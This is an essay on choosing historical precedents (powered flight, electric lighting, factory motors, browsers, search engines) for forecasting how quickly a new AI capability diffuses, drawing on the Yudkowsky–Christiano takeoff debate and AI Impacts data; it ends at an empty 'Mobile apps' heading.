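# Software or physical inventions: which precedents show how fast a new AI capability spreads

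## The sudden-unlock argument and its choice of precedents

Technology diffusion is the spread of a new product or technique from its first working version into general use. People who forecast the effects of artificial intelligence (AI) often reason from past cases of diffusion, and their forecasts differ partly because they pick different cases. Some are physical inventions, such as the aeroplane and the electric lamp, which quickly went from failing to working. Others are web browsers, search engines, cloud services and mobile apps, software that companies delivered over networks and devices people largely already had.

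The aeroplane and the lamp entered the debate through an argument about how AI will improve. The argument is that a single advance, called an unlock, can make a useless or weak technology work well enough to matter. People often use the same precedents to judge both whether an unlock is likely in AI and how fast the new ability would then spread, though these are separate questions.

### The missing component

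The argument starts from the fact that a technology depends on several components, most of which take inventors years or decades to work out. While one is missing, the technology does little that anyone would pay for, and outsiders see no progress. When someone supplies the missing component, the parts start to work together and the technology suddenly becomes much more useful, even if that last component was no bigger an advance than the earlier ones.

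Powered flight is the standard example of a sudden unlock. The Wright brothers could draw on earlier pioneers such as the glider builder Otto Lilienthal. According to the essay *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, they then tested wing shapes in a wind tunnel, built a light enough engine and found a way to control the machine, all in quick succession. An aircraft with good wings and a good engine but no means of control crashes, so the first two advances are of little use without the third. Similarly, an electric lamp whose filament burns out in minutes is of little use, however good the generator and wiring are.

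Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of the dangers of advanced AI, applied this reasoning to machine intelligence in 2008. Humans and chimpanzees share about 95% of their DNA, yet only humans build cities and spacecraft. Yudkowsky took this as a slight hint that general intelligence has a threshold, like "a machine that becomes far more powerful once the last gear is added." The wiki page *Missing gear for intelligence* distinguishes this idea from the claim that AI awaits a great conceptual breakthrough, a "secret sauce", because the last gear can be small. An AI system might be useless for AI research until a slight improvement lets it do some particular part of the work. A more recent version of the argument appears in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, an online companion to a book that argues against building superintelligent machines. In this version, the missing piece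 could be any of a dozen factors, and nobody knows in advance which.

### Worse versions usually come first

The best-known reply came from Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he argued that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build the worse version earlier. A slightly worse version of an extremely capable AI would already transform the world. Christiano therefore expected world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. On this view, growth can become very fast, but people will see it speeding up.

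The reply is based on the idea that most technologies combine many small innovations, so a product that lacks a few of them still works to some degree. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* uses guns as an example. Early guns were worse than crossbows. The arquebus was easier to use and did more damage, but it was slower and less accurate, and muskets and rifles came later. The essay allows two kinds of exception. In some technologies, such as a nuclear chain reaction, physics permits no partial success. In others, so few people are trying that one small team can make several breakthroughs before anyone else makes one. Both partly explain flight, though the essay puts most weight on the small number of people trying. That explanation applies poorly to AI, where the expected rewards attract a lot of money and talent.

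*Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, by AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, adds an argument from incentives. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI with the breadth of human ability.) Suppose a gun became a hundred times more useful once its bullets passed 500 metres per second. Gunmakers would then spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed. Bullet speed might jump, but the gun would also be much more expensive, so value for money would hardly change. AI Impacts presents this as a theoretical argument with little evidence either way.

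Yudkowsky answered Christiano's essay point by point in an exchange the two published in 2021. He granted that precursors nearly always exist, but argued that they need not have a proportionate share of the effect. A system with 19 of 20 critical insights need not have 95% of the final system's ability. The Wright brothers built prototypes, but these were not aircraft that flew 80% slower. In a nuclear pile, the reaction dies out at a neutron multiplication factor of 0.999 and grows at 1.001, although the two designs are almost identical.

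This is a good objection to inferring gradual results from gradual engineering progress, but it does not show that AI has such a threshold. The gradualist case is strongest where customers will pay for a partial product, because its makers then have the motive and the money to release it, and weakest for abilities that are worth almost nothing until they are nearly complete.

### How often technologies jump

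How common are such jumps? AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group last substantially updated in 2020, is an attempt to count them. It measures a jump in years of earlier progress. If a measure of performance rises from y₀ to y₁ over T years, and had been rising by g units a year, the size of the jump is

(y₁ − y₀)/g − T.

In the group's illustration, performance was 600 units five years ago and had been growing by two units a year. A new device now reaches 800 units. At the earlier rate, that 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years rather than five, so the device came 95 years early. For trends that grew exponentially, the researchers compared the new point with an exponential forecast instead. They called a jump large if it exceeded 100 years, and robust if they judged the earlier trend clear enough that the new point fell well outside any plausible continuation.

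The study examined 38 trends in about 21 areas of technology. Twenty trends contained at least one jump of more than ten years of progress, and twelve contained a large, robust jump. Ten events accounted for all the large, robust jumps, among them the first nuclear weapons, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables and the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic.

These proportions do not apply to technology in general, because AI Impacts started with inventions that looked abrupt. It found them through its own knowledge, searches and other people's suggestions, then looked for measures with usable historical data. It therefore treats its frequencies as a loose upper bound. Even in this selected group, trends averaged about one large robust jump per thousand years, although most jumps of all kinds came after 1800.

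How large a jump flight made depends on the measure. In AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records*, which covers 1903 to 1976, the only jump of more than ten years is a 19-year jump by the Fairey Delta 2, a jet aircraft, in 1956. The jump in the speed of crossing the Atlantic was much larger. John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew across non-stop in 1919 at about four times the speed of the fastest liners, and AI Impacts puts the jump in the speed of carrying a military payload at 351 years.

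*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) attributes the difference to range. The Wright Flyer had a top speed of about 30 miles per hour. If it had been able to cross the ocean in 1903, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships, too little to count as a discontinuity. But aircraft gained speed for sixteen years before they had the range of roughly 1,600 miles that the crossing required. When they could make the crossing, the record for ocean-crossing speed reflected all of that gain at once.

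Lighting is a less helpful precedent. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in light intensity* reports a single jump, worth roughly 1,000 years of progress, from argon flashes in 1943. Grace judges it not robust, though the rate of improvement did rise sharply at about that time, from around 0.5% a year to an average of 90% according to Grace, or 190% according to the case study. But these figures track the peak intensity of any artificial source, whereas a household replacing gas with electric light cared about cost, safety and convenience. The absence of a jump at the electric lamp is therefore weak evidence about the lamp's usefulness.

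The method also cannot easily measure the kind of event that the missing-component argument describes. For example, an airspeed series that begins in 1903 has no earlier rate to compare with the first powered flight. AI Impacts leaves such rises from zero out of its base rate because every measure starts from zero once. It argues that an important new ability would also cause a jump in some older, broader measure. The speed of Atlantic travel did jump, but only sixteen years after the Wrights first flew.

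### Arrival and spread

Those sixteen years are the main problem with using flight as a precedent for fast change. The Wright Flyer was a new capability, but it had little immediate effect on anything most people cared about. The first aeroplanes flew hundreds of feet, as Grace notes, and that was no use to travellers or shippers.

Other large engineering advances also came into regular use only years later, or never did. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, could carry a 98-word message in 16 hours, when the fastest ships took over a week. It worked for about a month, and the next working cable came eight years later. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship about five times as heavy as any before it, never filled its holds and ran at a loss for years. Its buyers used it to lay cable.

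Forecasters of AI use two terms for this difference. Capability takeoff is how fast the abilities of AI systems grow, and impact takeoff is how fast their effects on the world grow. Impact takeoff also depends on prices, laws, habits and the decisions of potential users. A laboratory could even use a capability internally before anyone outside can buy it.

Yudkowsky and Christiano both recognise a delay between a capability's appearance and its use. Christiano expects this delay to shrink as AI becomes more powerful. Yudkowsky expects regulation and slow-moving organisations to hold back ordinary economic effects, perhaps until an AI can bypass both. He gives the example of a flawless machine translator, which would leave most barriers to trade and migration in place because they have nothing to do with language. Someone can therefore expect a capability to arrive suddenly and still expect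 it to spread slowly.

Copying software costs almost nothing, but AI Impacts argues that this may speed its spread less than one would think. Its example is an audio player. A company can put a new player on every computer at once, but each computer already has a slightly inferior one, so people switch gradually. Cheap copying amplifies an existing jump in quality rather than creating one. By the same reasoning, a program far better than anything in use could spread very quickly.

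To measure spread, one has to say which stage of it is meant.

- Access is the share of people or firms who could use a capability today if they chose to. Writers on AI also call this deployment.
- Adoption is the decision to use it, which surveys usually measure as the share who use it at all.
- Intensity of use is how often, for how long and for which tasks adopters use it.
- Economic transformation is a change in how work and firms are organised that is large enough to show in output, productivity or industry structure.

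Diffusion covers the whole rise in how many people in a society use a technology and how much they use it. People can have access to a technology long before they use it heavily or reorganize their work around it. If a firm with 1,000 employees buys everyone a drafting tool on Monday, they all have access that day. By the end of the month, 600 might have tried it, but most of them use it for one email a week, and the firm has the same departments and deadlines as before. A survey of whether employees had ever used the tool would show 60% adoption, even though the firm's output hadn't changed.

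Researchers often describe adoption with a logistic curve, which has the shape of a stretched S:

s(t) = K/(1 + e^(−r(t − t₀))).

Here s(t) is the share of users at time t, K is the ceiling the share approaches, t₀ is the date it reaches half of K, and r sets how fast it rises. The share equals 10% of K when e^(−r(t − t₀)) = 9, which is ln 9/r years before t₀, and 90% of K the same interval after t₀. The rise from 10% to 90% of K therefore takes 2 ln 9/r, or about 4.4/r, years. If K is 80% of households and r is 0.5 a year, the share rises from 8% to 72% in about 8.8 years. If r is 2 a year, the same rise takes 2.2 years.

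An unlock may set the date when such a curve begins, but it does not by itself set the growth rate r or the ceiling K, and both can differ between stages of diffusion. Early data are also weak evidence about the ceiling. Well before the midpoint t₀, the curve is almost exactly exponential, so a small K with an early midpoint fits the first points about as well as a large K with a late one. A product that doubles its users every few months may eventually reach most of the population or only a small part of it.

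### Choosing the reference class

A forecaster who has no direct data on r can estimate it from similar technologies. A forecast's reference class is the set of past cases that supply its base rate, and every new technology belongs to many reference classes. An AI model is a machine that does something no earlier machine did, like the Wright Flyer, but it is also a program that reaches customers over the internet, like a search engine.

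Forecasters who already know how the cases turned out can choose precedents that fit their expectations. Someone who expects abrupt change can list fission, flight and the telegraph, while someone who expects gradual change can list guns and chess programs and dismiss each abrupt case as special. Yudkowsky complained that Christiano excluded every jump as belonging to the wrong class but included competitive manufacturing, where improvements are small and steady, without arguing for it. The complaint applies equally to Yudkowsky's own examples, which are memorable because they were sudden.

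A list of cases that fits its author's conclusion is weak evidence for it, because the author could have chosen other cases that support the opposite conclusion. The choice of trend to measure against leaves just as much discretion. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of its time if one expects ship sizes to grow exponentially, but 11 to 13 years ahead if one fits a curve that was already accelerating towards infinity.

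A reference class is better evidence if the forecaster chooses it before looking up how fast its members spread, and chooses it for features that plausibly affect that speed, such as whether users must buy new equipment or firms must retrain staff. The class should also include failures. People remember the browsers and search engines that succeeded, so a list drawn from memory will overstate how fast software spreads. The forecaster also has to measure every case from the same kind of event. Aviation looks much slower if one counts from the first flight in 1903 than from the first ticket an ordinary traveller could buy.

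## How flight and electric lighting spread

The Wright brothers made four powered flights in North Carolina on 17 December 1903, the longest covering 852 feet in 59 seconds. An airliner that could make a profit from passengers alone did not enter service until 1936. Thomas Edison demonstrated a practical electric lamp in 1879, and about fifty years later two-thirds of American homes had electricity. The reasons for these delays matter more to a forecast about software than their length does. Downloadable software needs no new runways, but its buyers may be as cautious and as attached to their old equipment as factory owners were in 1900.

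### Flight, 1903 to 1938

The Wrights spent two years improving their machine, and in October 1905 Wilbur flew 24 miles in 39 minutes. The brothers then stopped flying for more than two years. They were seeking a patent, which they received in May 1906, and they refused to show the aircraft to anyone who had not signed a contract. Governments hesitated to buy a machine their officers had not seen fly, so the pause was due to patenting and sales rather than engineering or manufacture.

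Contracts with the US Army and a French syndicate ended the stalemate in early 1908. Wilbur flew before crowds near Le Mans that August, and Orville flew for the army in Virginia in September. One of Orville's flights crashed, killing his passenger, Lieutenant Thomas Selfridge. The army still bought an aircraft the next year, for $30,000. The Wrights also sued rival builders, above all Glenn Curtiss, and the dispute lasted until American manufacturers pooled their patents in 1917. Historians disagree about how much the lawsuits held back American aviation.

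The First World War showed how fast factories could build aircraft when someone paid for them. American manufacturers made about 50 in 1914, 400 in 1916 and 14,000 in 1918, but only about 330 in 1920. A shortage of manufacturing capacity cannot explain why civil aviation stayed small after the war, when surplus aircraft were cheap and thousands of trained pilots were looking for work. It stayed small partly because most of the surplus aircraft were too small to carry many passengers. There were also few proper airfields and no lights to guide pilots at night, and cautious travellers had little reason to prefer an aeroplane to a train.

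Early airlines struggled to survive on fares. The first scheduled aeroplane service, across Tampa Bay in Florida in 1914, took one passenger at a time, carried about 1,200 people and closed after four months. Daily flights between London and Paris began in 1919, but the British operators stopped in early 1921 because they could not compete with subsidised French rivals, and resumed when the British government subsidised them too. In the United States, the money came from carrying mail. The Post Office began flying letters in 1918 and started to light its main route with beacons in 1923. Congress opened mail contracts to private airlines in 1925, and a 1926 law made the federal government responsible for licensing pilots, certifying aircraft and running the airways.

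American airlines carried about 6,000 passengers in 1926, about 170,000 in 1929 and more than a million in 1938. Better aircraft account for part of the rise. The Douglas DC-3, an all-metal plane with 21 seats, entered service in 1936, and American Airlines president C. R. Smith said it was the first airliner that could make money without carrying mail. Even in 1938, passengers made only about one trip for every hundred Americans.

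It's hard to divide those 33 years neatly between the aircraft and its surroundings. The aircraft had short range and high running costs, which engineers took until the mid-1930s to fix. The Wrights' secrecy, the patent suits and the lack of federal safety rules before 1926 were failures of people and institutions. Airfields and beacons were physical, but cities had little reason to build airfields until airlines wanted to use them, and airlines could not start without them.

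### Electric light in American homes

Edison's lamp was immediately useful to anyone with electricity, but hardly anyone had electricity. He began with small self-contained systems, one at his laboratory and another on a steamship. His Pearl Street Station in New York, the first commercial central power station in the United States, opened on 4 September 1882. According to the Census Bureau's *History and the Census*, it had six 27-ton generators and nearly 100,000 feet of underground copper wire, all to serve one square mile. The station could supply about 7,200 lamps, but after a month its 59 customers had about 400 between them.

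Pearl Street had more than 500 customers by 1884, and its design attracted investors although it lost money at first. Edison licensed stations in other American cities and in Europe within little more than a year. But each station served only a small area. Edison had chosen direct current at 110 volts partly for safety, because high-voltage arc street lamps had caused many accidents. At that voltage the wires wasted too much power over distance, so a company had to build another station every few blocks. Alternating current removed this limit from the mid-1890s, because utilities could send it at high voltage and then step it down.

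The price of electricity fell slowly, from about 24 cents a kilowatt-hour at Pearl Street in 1882 to a little under 17 cents for households at the start of the new century and 5.6 cents in 1932. Lamps also improved. Tungsten filaments, which came into general use around 1910, gave roughly three times as much light as Edison's carbon ones from the same current. Edison's companies also fought rival lamp makers over his patent. A court upheld it in 1891, and it expired in 1894, well before most homes could have had an electricity supply.

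Households also had other ways to light a room. IEEE REACH (2018), a history programme from the engineers' association IEEE, lists candles, kerosene, gasoline, several kinds of gas lamp and two kinds of electric light, all in use in the first decade of the twentieth century. When the White House got electricity in 1891, President Benjamin Harrison and his wife were so nervous that they had the staff work the switches, and some gas lights stayed until 1902. Electric lighting also required electricians to install the wiring. The Census Bureau estimates that the United States had about 1,200 electricians in 1880 and 15,000 in 1890, and it counted 212,964 in 1920.

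The share of American homes with electricity was 8% in 1907, 16% in 1912 and 34.7% in 1920, according to figures from the historian Schmidt in *The System Builders*. It reached about 67% in 1932, and the 1940 census found electric light in 78.7% of occupied homes. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* puts the time from 0% to 70% of households at about four decades. Counting from Pearl Street adds roughly ten years, a large difference for a figure that people use as a base rate.

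Much of the rise after 1918 came with a building boom. According to the encyclopedia article *Electrification, Household*, buyers could include modern wiring and even appliances in the mortgage on a new house. Rewiring an old house was disruptive and a separate expense, so older housing slowed adoption even on streets that had an electricity supply.

The main obstacle on farms was access. In 1932 more than 80% of urban homes had electricity but only 11% of farm homes did, largely because private utilities saw little profit in running miles of line to a few customers. The federal government began lending money to rural cooperatives on a large scale in 1936. By 1941 about 35% of farm homes had electricity, and by 1950 almost 80% did. A low national figure for the 1920s therefore reflects both families who had decided against electric light and families to whom no company had offered it.

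Homes also used more electricity once they had it. Residential consumption rose from 3.2 billion kilowatt-hours in 1920 to 24.1 billion in 1940, according to the Census Bureau's *Use of Electric Energy*. That is a 7.5-fold increase, while the share of homes with electricity little more than doubled. Population growth explains some of the difference, but the average electrified home also used more than twice as much electricity in 1940 as in 1920.

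### Electric power in factories

Electricity spread differently in factories, and economists have studied this history closely because the productivity gains came so late. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) reconstructs the history from engineers' papers, trade journals and census figures.

In a typical factory of the 1880s, one steam engine or water wheel turned heavy shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Belts carried the motion to shorter shafts and then to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the main shaft. All the shafts and belts ran all day, even when few machines were in use. Turning the shafts alone took between a third and three-quarters of the engine's power. If the engine broke down, every machine attached to it stopped.

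Manufacturers probably first drove machines with electric motors in 1883, but until 1885 most motors had less than one horsepower. When bigger ones appeared, owners usually replaced the steam engine with a motor and kept the shafts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in 1895, a single motor drove 1,200 looms through the old equipment, with power from a dam upriver. The mill gained a convenient source of power, but the work on the factory floor hardly changed. Where steam was already in place, motors could rarely compete on energy cost, as *How They Won the Market* on the engineering-history wiki ETHW points out, so they had to do something that steam could not easily do.

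During the 1890s some firms adopted group drive, in which each group of machines had its own motor and a short shaft. General Electric's plant in Schenectady, New York, had 43 motors in perhaps 40 workshops by 1892. A manager could run one workshop at night without turning the shafts in the others, and a breakdown stopped one group rather than the whole building. Group drive typically cut coal use by 20% to 25%, but fuel was only about 0.5% to 3% of a product's cost, so the saving lowered total cost by less than 1%.

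The big gains came from unit drive, in which every machine had its own motor. A few manufacturers tried it before 1900, but most engineers then advised against it for all but the largest machines. Unit drive could require five to seven times as much motor capacity, because each motor had to meet its own machine's peak demand. A motor shared by a group of machines only had to meet their average demand, since they rarely all worked hard at once.

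In return, the owner could put machines wherever the work required. Materials could move from one operation to the next in order, and cranes could travel through space that belts had filled. With less overhead machinery, factories were brighter and cleaner. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, add that firms could put up lighter, single-storey buildings because the structure no longer had to support the shafts. In 1901 Francis Crocker, a professor of electrical engineering, reported that electric driving often raised output by 20% to 30% with the same floor space, machines and workers. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed motors even if the motors had used several times as much power as shafts and belts.

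The advantages were public knowledge by 1901, but Devine concludes that unit drive became the usual form of electric drive only after the First World War. Nobody collected figures on unit drive at the time, so he relies on indirect evidence such as the continuing debate among engineers and the slow redesign of machine tools. Figures do exist for electric motors of all kinds, which supplied less than 5% of the power that drove factory machinery in 1899, 25% in 1909, 53% in 1919 and 78% in 1929.

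### Why the productivity gain came in the 1920s

Output per hour in American manufacturing rose by 12% between 1909 and 1919 and by 72% in the following decade, according to the index Devine uses. Output per unit of capital, which had been falling since 1879, rose by about half in the 1920s. David and Wright use a broader measure, total factor productivity, which compares output with labour and capital together. It grew by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929, after about three decades of growth below 1% a year. Growth quickened in 13 of the 14 main groups of industries, which suggests a common cause rather than a few lucky inventions.

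Part of the delay was physical. In 1901 few makers of machine tools designed them to connect directly to a motor, and a 1928 textbook still described built-in motors as a trend. Cheap power from utilities also came late. *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000) reports that the real price of electricity fell by only 1.3% a year from 1892 to 1902, then by 6.8% a year over the next decade and by 10% a year from 1912 to 1920. In 1909 factories still generated their own power for 64% of their motor capacity, but by 1919 utilities supplied the power for 57% of it.

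The rest of the delay came from the owners' circumstances and from what they knew. A factory with shafts and a good steam engine still worked, and few owners would scrap it early. Those who did convert had to learn how to use the new freedom, because a motor on every machine did not raise output by itself. In 1905 the Detroit Edison Company was offering to lend manufacturers motors and to do the engineering work free of charge. Economists call such spending on equipment, skills and new methods complementary investment. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, in *Similarities and Differences in the Adoption of General Purpose Technologies*, use the narrower term co-invention for the new processes that users have to devise. (A general-purpose technology is one that most industries use, that keeps improving and that prompts further inventions.)

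David and Wright give wages nearly as much weight as electricity in explaining the surge. Mass immigration from Europe stopped during the war, and later laws kept it low. After 1920, hourly pay in industry was 50% to 70% higher, relative to general prices, than ten years earlier. This gave employers a stronger reason to use labour well, just as high investment let them build new plants. If labour had stayed cheap, the surge might have been smaller even with the same motors.

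Newer research also suggests that individual factories benefited from electricity soon after adopting it, rather than decades later. *Powering Up Productivity* (Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues, 2020) found that labour productivity gains from electricity were rapid and long-lasting, and that organisational changes quickly followed adoption. *Gains from Factory Electrification* (Damron, 2025) studied North Carolina between 1905 and 1926 and also found higher productivity and output in plants that electrified, though the effects on workers were mixed.

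Quick gains in each factory are compatible with a late gain for the whole country. David, who had compared the dynamo with the computer in work from 1990 onwards, notes that a cost-saving technology adds most to productivity growth only after it has passed the halfway point of its spread. A simple version of the algebra shows why. Suppose that a new method reduces the inputs needed for each unit of output by a fraction d, and that a share s of output comes from factories that use it. Average productivity is then proportional to 1/(1 − ds), and it grows at the rate

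d·s′/(1 − ds),

where s′ is the yearly increase in s. On a logistic curve that rises to 100%, s′ is greatest when s is one half. The denominator keeps shrinking after that, so productivity growth peaks slightly later. If the method saves 30% of inputs, the peak comes when about 54% of output uses it, even though every factory gets its full saving on the first day.

The forty years between the first factory motor and the surge in productivity include both the slow spread of motors and the time some firms took to rearrange their work. National figures alone cannot separate the two, so they do not show that a typical firm needed forty years to learn. David warned against using the dynamo as a timetable for later technologies, because their paths depend on decisions people have yet to make.

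### Lamps and motors as separate cases

Writers who cite "electricity" as a precedent often mix the household figures with the factory story. The two curves differ even at similar dates.

| Approximate date | US homes with electricity | Factory drive power from electric motors |
|---|---|---|
| 1908 | 8% (1907) | 25% (1909) |
| 1920 | 35% (1920) | 53% (1919) |
| 1930 | 67% (1932) | 78% (1929) |

The columns also measure different things. The first counts every home equally, even a cottage with one lamp, while the second gives a large mill far more weight than a small workshop. Factories could get ahead of homes partly because they could generate their own power, which few families could afford.

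Electric lamps gave a family better light on the first evening without any reorganisation, so once a line reached the street, the main obstacles were the price of power and the cost of wiring. A manufacturer who merely replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little, since the large gains required a new layout and often a new building. The lamp is therefore a precedent for a product that works as soon as people have access to it, and the factory motor for one that delivers its full benefit only after its users change how they work.

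The electric lamp and the electric motor depended on the same power stations, so a forecaster who treats them as two independent examples of physical inventions spreading slowly is partly counting one power network twice. The Edison company promoted motors because factories bought power by day, while lamps used it at night. More demand from factories helped utilities build the larger, cheaper stations that also served homes.

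## How browsers, search engines and mobile apps reached their users

A web browser needs a computer and an internet connection, much as an electric lamp needs a power line. The number of people with a suitable device and connection grows over years or decades, but a new program can reach many of those people within days. Launch figures for famous apps mostly measure how fast a program spreads among people who already have the equipment, so they are a poor guide to how fast something spreads through a population that still lacks it.

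### What makes delivery fast

Copying a program costs almost nothing, but a copy is useless until somebody receives it, notices it and tries it. Software companies speed up these steps by using an installed base, the existing devices, accounts and connections through which they can deliver a new product. The share of a population that uses the product is b × u, where b is the share in the installed base and u is the share of those people who use the product. A good launch can raise u in a week, but the company usually has to wait for b to grow.

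Several practices help software spread. People can use a free product without deciding to buy it, and its maker can earn money from advertising or from something else it sells. Bundled programs are already on a device when someone buys it, and a default program opens unless the user picks another. Automatic updates then install new versions without users having to ask for them. In 2009 Thomas Duebendorfer and Stefan Frei compared how quickly browser users moved to a new version. Google's Chrome updated itself silently, and 97% of its users had the latest version within three weeks, compared with 24% for Opera, whose users had to install new versions by hand. A company that runs an AI model on its own servers can likewise replace it for everyone at once.

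Many programs also have network effects, meaning that they become more useful as more people use them. A messaging app with no other users is worthless, however cheap it is to copy, so network effects can hold a product back at first and speed it up later. A model that Frank Bass, a marketing scholar, published in 1969 describes this pattern:

ds/dt = (p + qs)(1 − s).

Here s is the share of eventual users who have already adopted, p is the rate at which people adopt regardless of what others do, and q measures how strongly existing users attract new ones. At launch s is close to zero, so growth depends almost entirely on p. The share reaches one half after ln(2 + q/p)/(p + q) years. If q is 0.5 a year and p is 0.01, that takes about 7.7 years, but if bundling or a default setting raises p to 0.1, it takes only 3.2. The model assumes that nobody stops using the product, so it is unreliable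 for apps that people try and abandon.

### Browsers

Tim Berners-Lee proposed the World Wide Web in 1989, but few people outside research used it before 1993, when programmers at the University of Illinois released the browser Mosaic. Wladawsky-Berger (2014) says Mosaic's easy graphical interface played a key role in making the internet popular. Marc Andreessen, one of Mosaic's developers, co-founded Netscape in 1994, and the company released the browser Navigator that December. By May 1995, Navigator accounted for 70% of browser use, according to a memo by Microsoft's Bill Gates that the U.S. Department of Justice later quoted in court.

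This growth was very fast, but it happened within a small group. Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, found that only 14% of American adults had internet access in 1995. Most of them used slow dial-up modems, which connected over telephone lines.

Microsoft answered with Internet Explorer, which it included from July 1995 in the copies of Windows 95 it licensed to computer makers. The licence forbade them to remove the browser. The US government sued Microsoft in 1998, and the trial judge, Thomas Penfield Jackson, described how browsers reached users in his findings of fact, which the U.S. Department of Justice (2006) has put online.

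Jackson found that two channels were far more efficient than any other: pre-installation on new computers and inclusion in the software that internet providers gave their customers. A very large majority of users got their browser in one of these ways, and most saw little reason to switch afterwards. Downloading was free but slow, and the connection could fail partway through. Enthusiasts had put up with that in Navigator's early days, but by the time of the trial downloads made up a small and shrinking part of the new browsers people used. Posting free discs also worked poorly, because recipients used fewer than 2% of them as the sender intended.

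Netscape Navigator lost its lead in less than three years. Findings on the U.S. Department of Justice website include both Microsoft's internal estimates and counts by AdKnowledge, an advertising company that logged which browser displayed its ads.

| Date | Navigator | Internet Explorer | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | above 80% | about 5% | Microsoft's estimates |
| January 1997 | 77% | 20% | AdKnowledge |
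| November 1997 | 55% | 36% | Microsoft's estimates |
| August 1998 | 48% | 49% | AdKnowledge |

Internet Explorer had become about as good as Navigator by late 1996, and it was free. Jackson accepted that both facts helped, but he did not think they explained why it overtook Navigator. Internet Explorer's gains sped up months before it began to win many product reviews against Navigator. Microsoft executives also doubted that a good free browser would be enough. "Once people are used to a product it is hard to change them," James Allchin wrote in late 1996, urging his colleagues to tie the browser more closely to Windows. Jackson concluded that Internet Explorer would not have overtaken Navigator in three years without Microsoft's restrictions on computer makers and its deals with other distributors.

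Microsoft replied that including the browser was a design decision made to benefit its customers, and that Netscape had boasted of virtually unlimited distribution. Netscape could send out as many copies as it liked, but the evidence on discs and downloads shows that few of the copies a company sends out may lead to regular use. In 2001 an appeals court upheld the central ruling that Microsoft had illegally maintained its monopoly in operating systems. It reversed other parts of the decision and removed Jackson from the case for speaking to reporters, but let his findings of fact stand.

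Meanwhile, the share of American adults online rose from 23% in 1996 to 41% in 1998, according to Pew Research Center's *The Internet Circa 1998* (2007). If browser shares roughly matched shares of users, Navigator's users rose from about 18% of American adults to about 20% while its market share fell from 80% to 50%. Internet Explorer's users rose from about 1% to 20%. Netscape was therefore losing newcomers more than existing users. Microsoft's data support this, with 57% of people who started using a browser in the second half of 1997 using Internet Explorer and 39% using Navigator. When the number of users is growing this fast, a company that controls the channel new users come through can take the lead without persuading many people to switch.

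Chrome entered a more settled market. Internet Explorer's share had passed 90% in the early 2000s, and Microsoft released no major new version between 2001 and 2006. Google launched Chrome in September 2008, and by May 2012 the web-traffic firm StatCounter recorded it slightly ahead of Internet Explorer worldwide, each with about a third of browser use. The share of American adults online rose only from 74% to 83% over those years, so Chrome must have grown mainly by winning people who already used another browser.

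Most Windows computers came with Internet Explorer, so Chrome's rise shows that a rival can beat a default within four years. But Google helped Chrome spread by advertising it on its search page and paying other software makers to offer it alongside their programs. Chrome later became the default browser on many Android phones, an advantage Internet Explorer once had on Windows.

### Search engines

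A search engine needs no installation, and a dissatisfied user can try another in seconds. Google took advantage of this, growing by its own count from about 10,000 queries a day in late 1998 to more than 100 million a day at the end of 2000. In *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, Vaheesan (2026) argues that courts have treated the company too gently, but accepts that it first beat AltaVista, HotBot and Lycos with a better tool.

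Google also had help from companies with larger audiences. Yahoo, then one of the most visited sites on the web, began to use Google's results in 2000, and AOL followed in 2002. Apple launched its Safari browser in 2003 with Google as the search engine. It is hard to say how much of Google's early growth came from these deals and how much from people recommending it to each other.

In 2020 the US government sued Google over its contracts with browser makers, phone makers and mobile carriers. Judge Amit Mehta of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled in his *Memorandum Opinion* (2024) that Google had used these contracts to maintain a monopoly illegally. Google already handled 80% of American queries in 2009. By 2020 it handled nearly 90%, and almost 95% on mobile devices. Mehta also called Google the industry's highest-quality search engine.

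In 2021, Google shared $26.3 billion of its advertising revenue with partners under contracts that made it the default search engine, almost four times its other search-specific costs combined. About half of all American queries came through those defaults, and another 20% came through copies of Chrome that people had downloaded themselves. Google estimated in 2020 that it would lose 60% to 80% of its queries on iPhones and Apple's other mobile devices if Apple chose a different default.

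Search data from Windows computers can be read in two ways. Windows comes with Microsoft's Edge browser, which uses Microsoft's Bing as its default search engine. Reason's *Federal Court Rules That Google Illegally Maintained a Monopoly* quotes the lawyer and economist Geoffrey Manne, who says Google still has 80% of searches on Windows devices and concludes that people go out of their way to use Google because they think it is better. But Judge Mehta found that within Edge, Bing has about 80% of searches and Google only 20%. Both figures can be right, because many Windows users install Chrome and search from there. Those who stay with Edge are less inclined to change a default or like Microsoft's products, so their behaviour is weak evidence of what everyone else would do.

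In a study reported in 2025, Hunt Allcott and colleagues varied how American desktop users came to use a search engine. When the researchers made Google users choose between search engines, Bing's share rose by only 1.1 percentage points. When they changed the default to Bing, many people did not switch back. A third of those who accepted payment to use Bing for two weeks wanted to keep it. Defaults evidently have a large effect on people who are not paying attention, while those who have to choose mostly pick the name they know. A good new product may therefore spread slowly because people have never tried it, even when trying it is free and takes seconds.

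The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) barred Google from making exclusive deals for its search engine, Chrome or its AI products, but still let it pay to be the default. Judge Mehta feared that a ban on payments would badly hurt the companies that depend on them. He also declined to require choice screens, which ask people to pick a search engine, because nobody had shown that they increased competition. Enforcers have appealed the decision to allow payments, and Google has appealed the monopoly ruling.

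Payment can also change defaults on devices people already own, so a company can reach phone owners without waiting for them to buy a new phone. A 2025 agreement between Google and Samsung, described in PPC Land's *Google must disclose ad auction changes in transparency ruling*, covered both new devices and those already in use.

### Mobile apps

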